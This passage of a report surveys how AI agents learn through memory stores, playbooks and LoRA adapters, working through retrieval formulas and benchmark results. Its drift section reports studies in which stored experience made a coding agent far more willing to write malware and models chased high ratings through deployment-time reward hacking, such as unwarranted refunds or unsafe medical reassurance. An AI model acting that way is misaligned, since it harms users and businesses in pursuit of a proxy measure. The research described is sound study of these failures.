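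On its own, the wiki did worse than ordinary search. The eight-point gain from adding it was measured on 25 questions about one company's files, after 128 sessions of work had gone into the wiki. That work would be worthwhile only if people kept asking questions about the same material.

Wikis help most when an answer has to draw on several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which needed facts from more than one file, Claude met 87 per cent of the criteria with a wiki and 73 per cent with search alone. In another legal task, where a single document often held the answer, the wiki made no clear difference. In a third, the agents wrote 68 pages about 10 documents. That wiki came to 203 kilobytes and the documents to 115, so using the wiki would hardly save an agent any reading.

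Several agents writing at once can also damage a shared store. In a simulated company acquisition, agents building a wiki all entered contract terms in one table and overwrote each other's work. A briefing based on this wiki contained 41 of the 57 facts it needed. Claude then reviewed the failures and revised the instructions for building the wiki, so that each contract had its own page, written by a single agent who quoted the terms exactly. Lorica reports that the new version captured all 57. The final score came from the same contracts Claude used for the revision, so the improvement might be smaller on others.

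### Finding a note by similarity

When a store has thousands of entries, the harness often searches it by comparing embeddings, the vectors that Voyager also uses to find its programs. The usual measure of how close two vectors are is cosine similarity. For a request q and an entry e,

cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖) = Σ qᵢeᵢ / (√Σqᵢ² × √Σeᵢ²)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

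Suppose a customer writes, "My mug arrived chipped. Can I have a new one by Friday?" Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Let the request be q = (2, 1, 2), which has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The store holds three entries, with vectors that also have length 3:

| Entry | Vector e | q · e | cos(q, e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods reported within seven days get express replacement | (1, 2, 2) | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
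| Gift wrapping adds one day to an order | (2, 2, −1) | 4 + 2 − 2 = 4 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| The warehouse is closed on Thursday for stocktaking | (−2, 1, 2) | −4 + 1 + 4 = 1 | 1/9 = 0.11 |

If the harness retrieves two entries, the agent gets the replacement rule and the note about gift wrapping. It doesn't see the note about the warehouse, so it may promise an impossible delivery. *RuleMem* (2026), which presents a memory system for long conversations, identifies this as a common failure, in which the search misses important evidence because its meaning is distant from the request. The system searches again with the text of any stored rule that applies. Here, a second search for "express replacement" might bring up the warehouse note.

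Retrieval can also return an entry on the right subject that lacks the important detail. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a memory system is told that a woman called Amara writes to her old teacher only when she is in her hometown. A user asks whether she would write from a distant resort. The search returns a vaguer entry, that she writes on "certain visits to places", and the model answers "Maybe", although the store held enough information to answer no.

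An early and influential system combined similarity with two other signals. Park and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, simulated a small town whose 25 inhabitants each ran on a language model and kept a running list of observations. To choose which ones a character should recall, the system computed

score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance was the observation's cosine similarity to the current situation. A language model rated each observation's importance from 1 to 10 when it was stored, with brushing one's teeth near the bottom and a break-up near the top. Recency shrank by a fixed factor for every hour since the character had last recalled the observation. The system scaled each of the three to between 0 and 1, then added them. With this score, a warehouse note from this morning could outrank an old note about gift wrapping whose wording is closer to the request.

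Newer systems can also take account of how useful an entry has been. *RIZZ* (2026) keeps two counts for each rule, H for the times it helped and A for the times it did harm, and ranks rules by

cos(q, e) × (1 + 0.30 × (H − A))

where it keeps the second factor between 0.30 and 3.00. If we apply this to the shop's entries, a warehouse note that had helped five times would have a factor of 2.5 and a score of 0.28. That is still below the 0.44 of a gift-wrapping note with no record at all, so a good record can't always make up for low similarity.

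### Searching through files

An agent can instead find its notes by looking through files, as a programmer does in a project. Anthropic's memory tool gives the model commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete files in one folder. When a developer turns the tool on, the system adds a standing instruction for the model to check this folder before doing anything else and to save its progress, because the context may be cleared at any moment.

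Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives an example in which a user asks for help with a customer's complaint. The model lists the folder and finds two files, `customer_service_guidelines.xml` and `refund_policies.xml`. It opens the first and reads that it should use the customer's first name and empathetic language. Then it asks for the details of the complaint. The developer's software carries out each command, so the notes are ordinary files that a person can read and change.

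The model chooses a file by its name, without using vectors. If the rule about damaged goods had been in the file on refunds, the model would have missed it unless it decided to look there too. For larger collections, Claude Code loads one file of instructions at the start and finds the rest with two standard search commands, glob, which matches file names, and grep, which matches text inside files. A grep for "chipped" misses a note that says "damaged", which an embedding search would probably find. But grep matches an order number exactly, and the model can try another word if the first search fails. Anthropic counts it as an advantage that this kind of search needs no index that could go out of date. However, it is slower because the model takes several steps to reach a note.

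The evidence that the memory tool improves performance is weak. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that, on a set of internal search tasks, the tool and a feature that removes old tool results from the context together improved performance by 39 per cent. Removing old results alone improved it by 29 per cent, so most of the gain came from that feature.

### Learning by editing a playbook

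The methods so far add lessons as they come up. A developer can also have an agent practise and then revise a body of advice. An early example is ExpeL, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024). Their agent attempted a set of training tasks, with several tries at each. A model then compared failures with successes on the same task, and looked for patterns among successes on different tasks. The model kept a list of general insights, and at each step it could add an insight, edit one, or vote one up or down. An insight that lost enough votes was removed. On a new task, the agent received the list and a few similar successful attempts, while its weights stayed the same.

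*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), known as ACE, develops this into a "playbook" and divides the work among three roles, all of which a language model fills. The generator attempts a task with the current playbook in its context. The reflector reads what happened and works out which advice helped, which misled, and what was missing. The curator turns these findings into a few short entries. Each entry has an identifier and two counters. In the shop, one might look like this:

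```
returns-07   helpful: 3   harmful: 0
When an item arrived damaged and the customer reports it
within seven days, order an express replacement.
```

Suppose the agent follows this entry for a chipped vase, and the order fails because the vase is out of stock. The reflector finds that the rule was right but that the agent should have checked the stock first. The curator writes this lesson as a new entry, returns-08. Ordinary code then adds it to the playbook and raises the first counter of returns-07 to 4. The text of returns-07 and all the other entries doesn't change. If a model instead rewrote the whole playbook after each task, it could lose the seven-day limit while adding the point about stock. ACE also periodically compares entries by their embeddings and removes near-duplicates.

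ACE outperformed strong earlier methods by an average of 10.6 per cent on agent tasks and 8.6 per cent on financial tasks. It could learn without being given correct answers when the environment gave clear feedback, such as whether a program had run. Without reliable feedback, the reflector based its lessons on mistaken judgements, so the playbook could make performance worse. Sonnet 4.6's notes had the same weakness because they included untested guesses.

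Developers chose ACE's division into three roles by hand. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets an agent revise the procedure for building the playbook as well as the playbook itself. The method reached higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks with 4.8 times fewer attempts. The text it built ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task.

### A stored rule that the agent seldom saw

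*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested whether agents get better at tasks that recur. The agent worked through a sequence of 200 puzzles, in each of which a hidden rule turned one coloured grid into another. Each of 25 rules appeared eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid. The agent could ask for examples of the rule or submit an answer. It lost one point for every example and every wrong answer, and 16 for an unsolved puzzle. An agent that remembered each rule perfectly would lose points only the first time the rule appeared.

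After the sequence, the agent attempted 100 new puzzles that used the same rules. Let U be its average cost, and U₀ the average cost of the same agent when the researchers wiped its store before every puzzle. The share saved is

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

The table shows results for one model, GLM-5.3 Flash. In three rows it runs in prime-agent, a publicly available harness with its own memory.

| What the agent used | Share saved |
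|---|---|
| prime-agent as supplied | 0.25 |
| prime-agent, with a request to save notes liberally | 0.26 |
| No harness, but automatic replay of old examples | 0.44 |
| prime-agent, with expert guidance | 0.74 |
| No harness, but one checked program for each rule | 0.81 |

The harness did worse than a simple cache that contained no rules. The agent had written a rule in words for every type of puzzle, but the harness put only six entries into the context and selected them before the next puzzle was known. The right rule reached the model on only 40 of 154 returns (26 per cent). The cache looked up old examples by the puzzle's identifier, so it always found them.

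The shop's agent ordered the right delivery 95 per cent of the time with the rule in its context and 10 per cent without it. If retrieval found the rule in 26 per cent of cases instead of 80, the formula from *Memento-Skills* gives a success rate of 0.26 × 0.95 + 0.74 × 0.10 = 0.32, down from 0.78.

With another model, GPT-6 Luna, lessons got lost at other points. prime-agent kept an entry for later sessions only if the agent marked it as global, which the agent never did. Another harness, hermes-agent, loaded its stored skills every time, but they contained only general advice. openclaw never moved anything into its long-term memory. When Lenton and colleagues told the agents to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples, save it and reuse it, all three harnesses saved between 62 and 72 per cent. The stores could hold what the agents needed, but the default instructions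 didn't get the agents to save it.

These results may somewhat underrate prime-agent, because some of its built-in skills, including one for refining its memory, failed to load. The puzzles also suit exact lookup unusually well because each comes with an identifier for its rule. A customer reporting a chipped mug doesn't name the policy that applies.

A model may not use what it retrieves. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may overlook a note in its context, misread when it applies, or follow it after circumstances have changed. Lenton and colleagues had GLM write notes for a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. Even when GLM followed the expert guidance and left 104 notes and files, the smaller model saved only 1 per cent. It saved 34 per cent when the researchers also gave it the guidance.

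## What a store can hold compared with the weights

The rule about express replacement fits in one sentence. Other lessons are harder to write down, such as a sense of which customers are about to give up on the shop, or a branch of mathematics missing from the model's training. If the model can learn such lessons only through training that changes its weights, developers will change the weights, and the readable store will hold only the minor lessons.

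### Learning in stages

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating the same small model, Qwen3-8B.

| Family | Methods | What an update changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | GEPA, ACE | The text that precedes each task |
| Supervised fine-tuning | SFT, SDFT | The weights, using examples |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO, SDPO | The weights, using scored attempts |
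| Context compression | Cartridges, In-place TTT | A small trained add-on, or a few weights for one input |

GEPA has a model rewrite the standing instructions many times and keeps the versions that score best. ACE is the playbook method from the previous section. SDFT trains the model on new examples while pulling its answers towards those it gave before the update. GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and makes the better attempts more likely.

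The model learned in stages, and the researchers tested it on every stage after each update. Let R(i, j) be its score on stage j after it has learned stage i. With K stages, the average effect of later learning on earlier skills is

BWT = 1/(K − 1) × Σ (R(K, k) − R(k, k))

where k runs from 1 to K − 1. BWT stands for backward transfer, and a negative value means that the model has forgotten something. Suppose the shop's agent handles 90 per cent of returns correctly after learning about returns, but only 60 per cent after going on to learn about warranties. Its BWT is −30 points.

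In the first test, the model learned to call software tools, then to answer numerical questions about company finances, then to answer biology questions. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40 per cent but lost nearly all of this gain during the biology stage. ACE followed the same pattern a little less sharply. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above those of the untrained model. The two compression methods forgot less than the prompts but learned little.

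The design of the test probably explains part of the loss. Each prompt-based method carried a single prompt or playbook from stage to stage and revised it for the current subject. An operator could instead save the finance prompt and reload it for finance questions. Each subject also had its own answer format, and any answer in the wrong format scored zero. A model that knew the answer to a finance question but wrote it in the biology format would look as if it had forgotten.

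The second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA learned these best because it wrote them into the prompt, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, a loss of about three correct answers out of 50. Many of the "changes" were only new formatting. When the researchers filtered these out and gave partial credit, most of the apparent damage to unchanged facts from weight updates disappeared. GRPO then scored about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, while SFT and SDFT learned almost nothing.

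Weights may have an advantage when a pattern is spread thinly over many examples. In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their share prices would rise over the next 30 days. ACE improved on past years but failed on future ones, while SDFT reached about 62 per cent on future years. This result is plausible because no single report contains a lesson that an agent could write down. But it is uncertain, because with 50 test reports per year, chance can easily move a score by seven points.

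The playbook did help when the tasks resembled one another. In a webmail program, the agent had to complete chains of steps, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. ACE raised the success rate of a larger model, Qwen-32B, on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent, though the researchers did not set aside separate chains for testing.

They conclude that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these settings, but they tested a single evolving prompt, mostly in a small model with its reasoning mode switched off. A store with many entries, from which the harness picks the relevant ones, might have led to much less forgetting.

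### When tasks share an environment

An agent in a job usually works with the same systems every day. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with Qwen3.5-9B. The agent worked through 109 tasks in four environments: repairing the Python library xarray, managing files through apps, measuring substances in a simulated laboratory, and correcting database queries. Each task was scored before the agent could learn from it.

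One approach gave the agent full, unsummarised records of its earlier attempts so that it could learn through the context. The other updated its weights by training it with GRPO after each round of attempts. The table shows the best average result for each approach.

| What changed between tasks | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8 |
| Weights | 37.0 |
| Context | 49.4 |
| Both | 51.6 |

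The context alone added 20.6 points and training alone added 8.2. Together they added only 22.8, so the agent probably learned many of the same things from both. The extra 2.2 points from combining them are uncertain, since adding training to the best context method improved the result in only 13 or 14 of 20 comparisons.

Training corrected the agent's habit of skipping checks, which it developed when it had old attempts in its context. Those attempts let it stop looking up things it already knew, but it also began to skip checks that each new task needed. In the database environment, it increasingly submitted its query without running it first. When Mirtaheri and colleagues added GRPO, the agent checked more often and still made few unnecessary lookups. On a task that involved splitting an electricity bill between roommates, it succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts with context alone. With GRPO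 added, it succeeded in all 16 and was more likely to reread its payment requests before finishing.

The shop's agent could pick up the same habit by copying the steps of old returns without checking the new customer's delivery date. A standing instruction or a harness that blocks orders until the check has run might prevent this. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested neither, so their experiment doesn't show that the habit of checking has to be in the weights.

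### Turning a skill into an adapter

Some researchers convert written skills into small additions to the weights, called LoRA adapters. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

Here r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets how strongly the adapter acts. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, B and A together contain 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares an adapter's size to a short phone video's and says adapters can't handle larger changes of skill.

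*Skill-to-LoRA* (Zhang and Qi, 2026) makes one adapter of about 24 megabytes for each skill. A model reads the skill's SKILL.md file, invents requests that call for the skill, and responds to each request with the file still in its context. Training then adjusts the adapter until the model gives similar responses without the file.

The test covered 21 skills from SWE-Skills-Bench on 210 tasks. The model solved 59 tasks without skills, 54 with the full text of the skill and 65 with the adapter. The adapter's lead over the text was 11 tasks, or 5.2 percentage points, but each task had only one scored result, so chance could account for some of it. With the adapter, the model also used 6.6 per cent fewer tokens per step than with the text, though the paper's detailed results imply a larger saving.

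In a smaller test, Zhang and Qi deliberately loaded the wrong adapter. The right adapter solved 46.7 per cent of tasks, while the adapter for the least similar skill still solved 35.6 per cent, the same share as the right skill's text. Some of the benefit seems to come from something the adapters share, perhaps practice in orderly software work, and a reader would not find it in the skill file.

*LatentSkill* (2026) presents a faster method. A hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network, reads a skill and generates an adapter in a single pass. Its training used about 171,000 public skill documents, then records of a stronger model at work. In the household game ALFWorld, replacing written skills with adapters raised success from 52.9 to 74.3 per cent in familiar rooms and from 56.0 to 69.4 per cent in new ones. The adapters also cut input tokens by about 64 per cent.

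Moving a skill into the weights doesn't help by itself. Training a separate adapter for each skill on the same records gave a success rate of only 45.7 per cent in familiar rooms, lower than with the text.

An operator can remove an adapter by setting its strength to zero, which restores the original model. At other strengths, the effect is less predictable. In familiar rooms, success rose from 43.6 per cent at zero to 74.3 per cent at 0.6, then fell to 22.9 per cent at 1.2. Adapters can also interfere with each other. For one type of chore, the right adapter alone won 21 of 31 games. Adding a second skill's adapter directly to it lowered the total to 20, while splitting both skills into parts and including the shared parts only once raised it to 25.

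Each form leaves an operator with different options:

| Where the lesson is | What a person can read | What an operator can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Note or skill file | Every line | Any line |
| Adapter | The source text, if someone kept it | The whole adapter |
| The model's own weights | The training data, if someone kept it | Everything since an earlier checkpoint |

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that nobody can delete a fact from the weights the way they can delete a database row. Weight updates also leave no record of where a change came from. If the shop extends its limit for damaged goods from seven days to fourteen, someone can correct the note by changing one word. With an adapter, they have to edit the source text, generate a new adapter and test it. Zhang and Qi warn that an adapter learns the main effect of a skill but may lose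 rare exceptions. For example, the skill file might say never to send batteries by express, but an agent using the adapter made from that file might send them that way anyway.

Adding an adapter Δ also changes the model that testers approved. The agent (θ\*, M) becomes (θ\* + Δ, M), and the new agent needs its own tests.

### Whether a store can hold a new field

Some learning may not fit in a context at all. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a model with fixed weights can't reproduce what a learning algorithm achieves by changing weights over millions of steps. He calls this a narrow point and does not conclude that language models can't reach superintelligence.

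In the discussion under the essay, Byrnes proposes a thought experiment. Developers train a model on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask it hard questions that go beyond the books. He predicts that the model would fail.

A language model produces each token in one forward pass through a fixed number of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Concepts in linear algebra also build on one another. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If the weights contain none of this, the model has to build the whole chain within one pass, and Byrnes thinks it has too few layers to do so. It has to start again for the next token, and any notes it has written are more text that it doesn't understand. A human student can use her notes because weeks of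 study have changed her brain.

One commenter replies that writing gets around the limit on layers. Information can't travel from a late layer back to an early one within a pass, but the model can write down its results and read them in the next pass. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can perform up to L × T sequential steps. Each token carries little information between passes, less than 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000. But reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that its own early layers can quickly absorb, though the commenter concedes that current models are bad at this. Byrnes answers that such explanations amount to a better textbook, and that no textbook could be good enough.

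Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it, and the results above don't settle the question, because the tasks required new facts and procedures but few new concepts. Byrnes expects models to struggle with intricate, unfamiliar code. In the xarray tasks, putting old attempts in the context raised the success rate from 13.4 to as much as 39.4 per cent, but xarray is a public library that was probably in the model's training data. In March 2026, Byrnes also cited mathematicians who had seen no new conceptual frames from language models, but AI's results in mathematics since then have made this much weaker evidence.

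Stored code could help with part of the problem, because a program that finds eigenvectors works whether or not the model understands them. But the model would still have to recognise when a task requires eigenvectors, and Byrnes thinks that kind of understanding has to be in the weights.

### Learning a job

Most jobs don't require anyone to master a field that is missing from their education. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on what its author calls "prosaic continual learning", argues that notes and long contexts are enough for learning at work. After each task, the agent writes a few short memories that stay in its context, and detailed documentation that it can look up later. Suppose the context holds a million tokens, of which the agent needs half for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the space lasts

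(1,000,000 − 500,000) / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

The author expects that by then developers will have released a better model, which can take over and compress the memories. The notes supply information about the job, while gains in general intelligence come from the ordinary training of each new model.

The essay's numbers are invented to show how much room there is, and they depend on the agent discarding nearly everything it sees. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens of screenshots cover at most half an hour of computer work. If text and audio are enough, several months of experience might fit in about 40 million tokens, which is still 80 times the space the essay sets aside for memories.

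A large context also helps little if the model can't find what it needs in it. Without any learning, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which accepts a million tokens, completed 7 per cent of three-step chains in the webmail test, while DeepSeek V3.2, which accepts 128,000, completed 30 per cent. Both are older models, and they differ in much more than context length.

For work like the shop's, the evidence favours the essay. The agent needs policies, procedures and the quirks of a few systems, and in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, records of past work were more effective than training for learning such things. Even AI research may need less conceptual learning than Byrnes's example suggests. The commenter who disagreed with him argues that many improvements can still be made with concepts that models already have.

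In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) doubt that memory is enough in the long run. They argue that a frozen model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its environment, and that its store either grows without limit or loses important details through compression. They propose that agents learn quickly through memory, with occasional training to move lasting lessons into the weights. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) works on this training step, called "experience distillation", so that the agent no longer needs the original records.

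Developers can train occasionally and still vet each checkpoint. They could collect lessons in stores for several months, train a new model on the ones they have reviewed, and test it before release.

### Why developers may keep the text

*LatentSkill* notes that three widely used coding tools, Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, have adopted Anthropic's format for readable skills. A company can give the same skill file to models from different developers and correct it without training. An adapter fits only the model it was made for, so a company has to remake its adapters whenever it changes models. *When Memories Get Good* raises this as an objection to customised weights, and adds that such weights may undo the savings from processing many users' requests together. Software that serves many adapters on one shared model could preserve some of those savings.

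The main reason to put skills in the weights instead is that written skills give an agent more text to read. In ALFWorld games set in familiar rooms, an agent with written skills took 30.8 steps on average and read about 1,210 input tokens per step, or roughly 37,000 in all. With LatentSkill's adapters, it took 28.4 steps at about 440 tokens each, or 12,500 in all. Caching lowers the price of text that an agent reads repeatedly, but the text still takes up space in the context. If an agent uses a skill thousands of times a day, a company could quickly recover the cost of making an adapter.

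Companies may also want to keep their procedures secret. A user can sometimes trick an agent into revealing a skill that is in its context, and LatentSkill lists removing the text from the context as an advantage. But an auditor who receives only the adapter can't read the skill either. The company could also provide the source text, but the auditor would still have to test the adapter, because it may have lost some of the skill's rules or gained behaviors that the text doesn't mention.

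## Drift from ordinary use

Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour or stored content that departs from what the operator intended and involves no attacker. It can happen while the weights stay fixed.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and distil strategies from its attempts. They then sent it 160 requests for malware. The model (Qwen3-Coder-480B) refused 99.4 per cent of these requests without the strategies and 54.4 per cent with them in its context. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The remaining quarter of the requests made with the strategies in context counted as neither refusals nor successes.

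The strategies came from harmless repair work, and the weights were the same in both tests. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without questioning it. A list of ways to finish coding jobs may lead the model to treat a request for malware as one more job. But the comparison was with an empty context, so part of the effect may come from putting any long technical text before the request.

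In the shop, ordinary use could spoil the memory store in at least four ways. The agent might notice that refunds earn high ratings and start offering them to everyone. A model that tidies the notes might drop the seven-day limit from the rule on damaged goods. The shop might extend the limit to fourteen days and leave the old note in place. Or the agent might apply a correct note to the wrong customer.

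### Lessons from misleading feedback

An agent that stores its successes needs some sign of success, such as a customer's rating, and the sign can mislead. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback followed by a new request. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance to a person with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breaths, because its history linked such advice with success.

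Without the histories, none of the seven models gave an unsafe response. With them, models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best past feedback in more than 60 per cent of cases, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. The researchers call this deployment-time reward hacking, in which the agent pursues the measure of success instead of the goal it stands for. Because they wrote the histories to make the bad shortcut look good, the rates show how models react to a misleading history, but not how often ordinary work produces one.

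A longer simulation shows how such a history might arise. An agent running on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and every ten rounds the researchers gave it the same kind of ten-query test. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings.

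Shao and colleagues also studied changes to the weights, using Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and trains on its own solutions. They trained two models for 200 steps and tested them with harmful requests every ten steps. Safety declined more gradually than it had with a store, although the training material contained nothing openly harmful. Regular tests could catch such a steady decline early, whereas an agent with a store might pass one test and fail the next because of a single customer, though the researchers could find that customer in the logs. The contrast rests on one service simulation with ten queries per test, so it's unclear how typical the sudden change is.

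As a remedy, they added an instruction to treat memories as references rather than rules and to decide independently in the current context. Across the 40 cases, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. The coding agent's refusal rate for malware requests rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the test on eleven newer models, again with 40 cases. The two teams overlap, so this isn't a fully independent replication. Averaging their results over the eleven models gives these shares of unsafe responses:

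| Field | No memory (%) | Memory (%) | Memory and a warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 | 54 |
| Service | 1 | 89 | 80 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 | 55 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 | 24 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception to the averages, giving no unsafe responses in any field, with or without memory. Each of the other ten models gave unsafe responses in at least 90 per cent of the service cases. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it suggests that some models can read a misleading history without following it. In sales, the other ten models were often unsafe even without memory, so memory accounts for only part of the 81 per cent.

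The warning's effect varied by model and field. It cut GPT-5.2's unsafe rate in sales from 100 per cent to zero but left it at 100 per cent in service. Two other models' unsafe rates in sales rose from 80 to 100 per cent with the warning. With ten cases per field, that increase is two cases per model and could be chance.

### Distortion by repeated summarising

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, use the term semantic drift for the gradual distortion of facts as a model summarises its own summaries. Even a single summary can distort facts. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, in *Remembering More, Risking More*, give the example of an assistant that has handled two emails about severance pay, one promising an employee £15,000 and the other promising a different employee £25,000. The memory system merges them into "£15K–£25K for European staff". When a third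 employee asks what to expect, the assistant promises £20,000, a figure that appears in neither email.

Drift can worsen as a model keeps updating its memory. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. GPT-5.4 then wrote lessons from the correct solutions. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle and went through the whole set repeatedly, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100 to about 53 per cent by the tenth pass. When it wrote lessons from all the puzzles at once, its accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. Since the puzzles and solutions were the same, the damage must have come from updating the lessons one puzzle at a time.

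To find out which part of the updating was responsible, the researchers took away one part at a time and tested GPT-5.4 after 400 steps:

| How the model updated its store | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing entries | 43.2 |
| Only added entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Added and deleted entries, but never edited one | 64.0 |
| Only added entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
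| Kept the raw records | 76.6 |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step, but banning it gained only 6.8 points by itself, and hiding the old entries gained another 20. Old summaries seem to do much of their harm by influencing new ones. Deletion helped, presumably because it removed some of the bad lessons.

The entries also show that the model sometimes groups tasks that only look alike, or drops the condition under which a lesson applies. In some tasks in the household game ALFWorld, for example, the player must put an object somewhere, while in others the player must clean it first, and lessons from one type misled the agent on the other. When all its examples came from one narrow type of puzzle, the model wrote lessons that worked for those puzzles but failed on simple variations. In a shopping test, one stored procedure made the agent keep clicking "Next" instead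 of "Buy Now", and removing it raised the success rate.

Stronger agents with full control of their stores did better at first but also declined. Zhang and colleagues let four models inspect, revise and delete their own entries in a coding harness:

| Model | No memory (%) | Best point (%) | After 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
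| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Some decline from the best result is expected, because the best of many measurements is usually partly luck, so a comparison with no memory is fairer. After 400 steps, only Claude Sonnet 5 still performed better with its store than without one.

Summaries can also misstate when something happened or how certain it was. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) finds that both errors become more common as notes are repeatedly rewritten. For example, "the customer may return the lamp" could become "the customer has returned the lamp." When the researchers replaced a correct note with a distorted one, three models failed 84 to 93 percentage points more often on questions that depended on it. Removing the note raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 points, so in this test a distorted note was only slightly better than no note.

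A more capable model doesn't necessarily make up for a bad summary. In the game Battleship, a player fires at squares on a hidden grid. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) describes a small test in which the players' notes left out their own earlier shots. Claude Opus kept repeating the same opening and tried only 2.8 different squares per game. A small Llama model behaved more randomly, tried 16.5 different squares per game and scored more hits. The test used only eight boards per condition, and the paper describes the result as suggestive.

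One remedy is to keep the original records and summarise only when needed. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents this choice, the agents kept mostly raw records and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise at every step. *AMBER* (2026) finds a similar benefit within single web tasks. When an agent overwrote its notes at each step, a message about a rejected action survived to the second step in only 26 per cent of cases and to the fifth in less than 1 per cent. That agent repeated the rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for an agent that only added notes. But raw records grow without limit, and they keep facts that are no longer true.

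### Facts that go out of date

Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an assistant that has to confirm a postal address. The current email thread corrects the postcode, but the assistant uses the old address stored in its memory from earlier correspondence. Similarity search doesn't prevent this, because an outdated note about an address is just as relevant to the question as a current one.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with changing facts that Bronsdon cites. Each run had 160 tasks in four phases. At first, one tool was right for a certain kind of task. In the third phase, another tool became the right one, but nothing in the request showed the change. During this reversal, an agent whose store kept every entry active succeeded on 21 per cent of tasks, compared with 31 per cent for an agent with no memory and 95 per cent for an agent whose store withdrew contradicted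 entries.

Replacing old entries with new ones also scored 21 per cent in this test. The store accepted a new entry only after a success, and an agent that kept choosing the old tool rarely succeeded with the new one.

A simple condition describes when old entries make memory worse than nothing. Let p be the probability that the search returns an outdated entry, h the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit from entries that are still correct. The store does net harm if

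p × h > b

If the shop's old seven-day rule appears in 80 per cent of relevant requests and the agent follows it half the time, the rule causes errors in 40 per cent of them. The memory store would be worth having only if its other entries prevented at least as many errors.

TEPA, the system that withdraws entries, counts how often events have supported an entry (s) and contradicted it (f). It estimates the chance that the entry is still valid as

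q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

and withdraws the entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Suppose ten successful orders have supported the seven-day rule, so that q = 11/12, or 0.92. It would then take 25 contradictions to bring q below 0.3. TEPA therefore also withdraws an entry when its recent success rate falls below 34 per cent, which usually happens much sooner. Withdrawn entries go into an archive, where people can still read them.

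The reversal test used a fixed program in place of the language model, so its scores measure the effects of the store's design, but not how often a real model would rely on an old note. Zhou and colleagues also had a language model answer questions about facts that had changed. It got 58 per cent right when all entries stayed active and 89 per cent with TEPA. Keeping only the latest value for each fact also gave 89 per cent, because in this test the system received the new facts directly and didn't have to infer them from failures.

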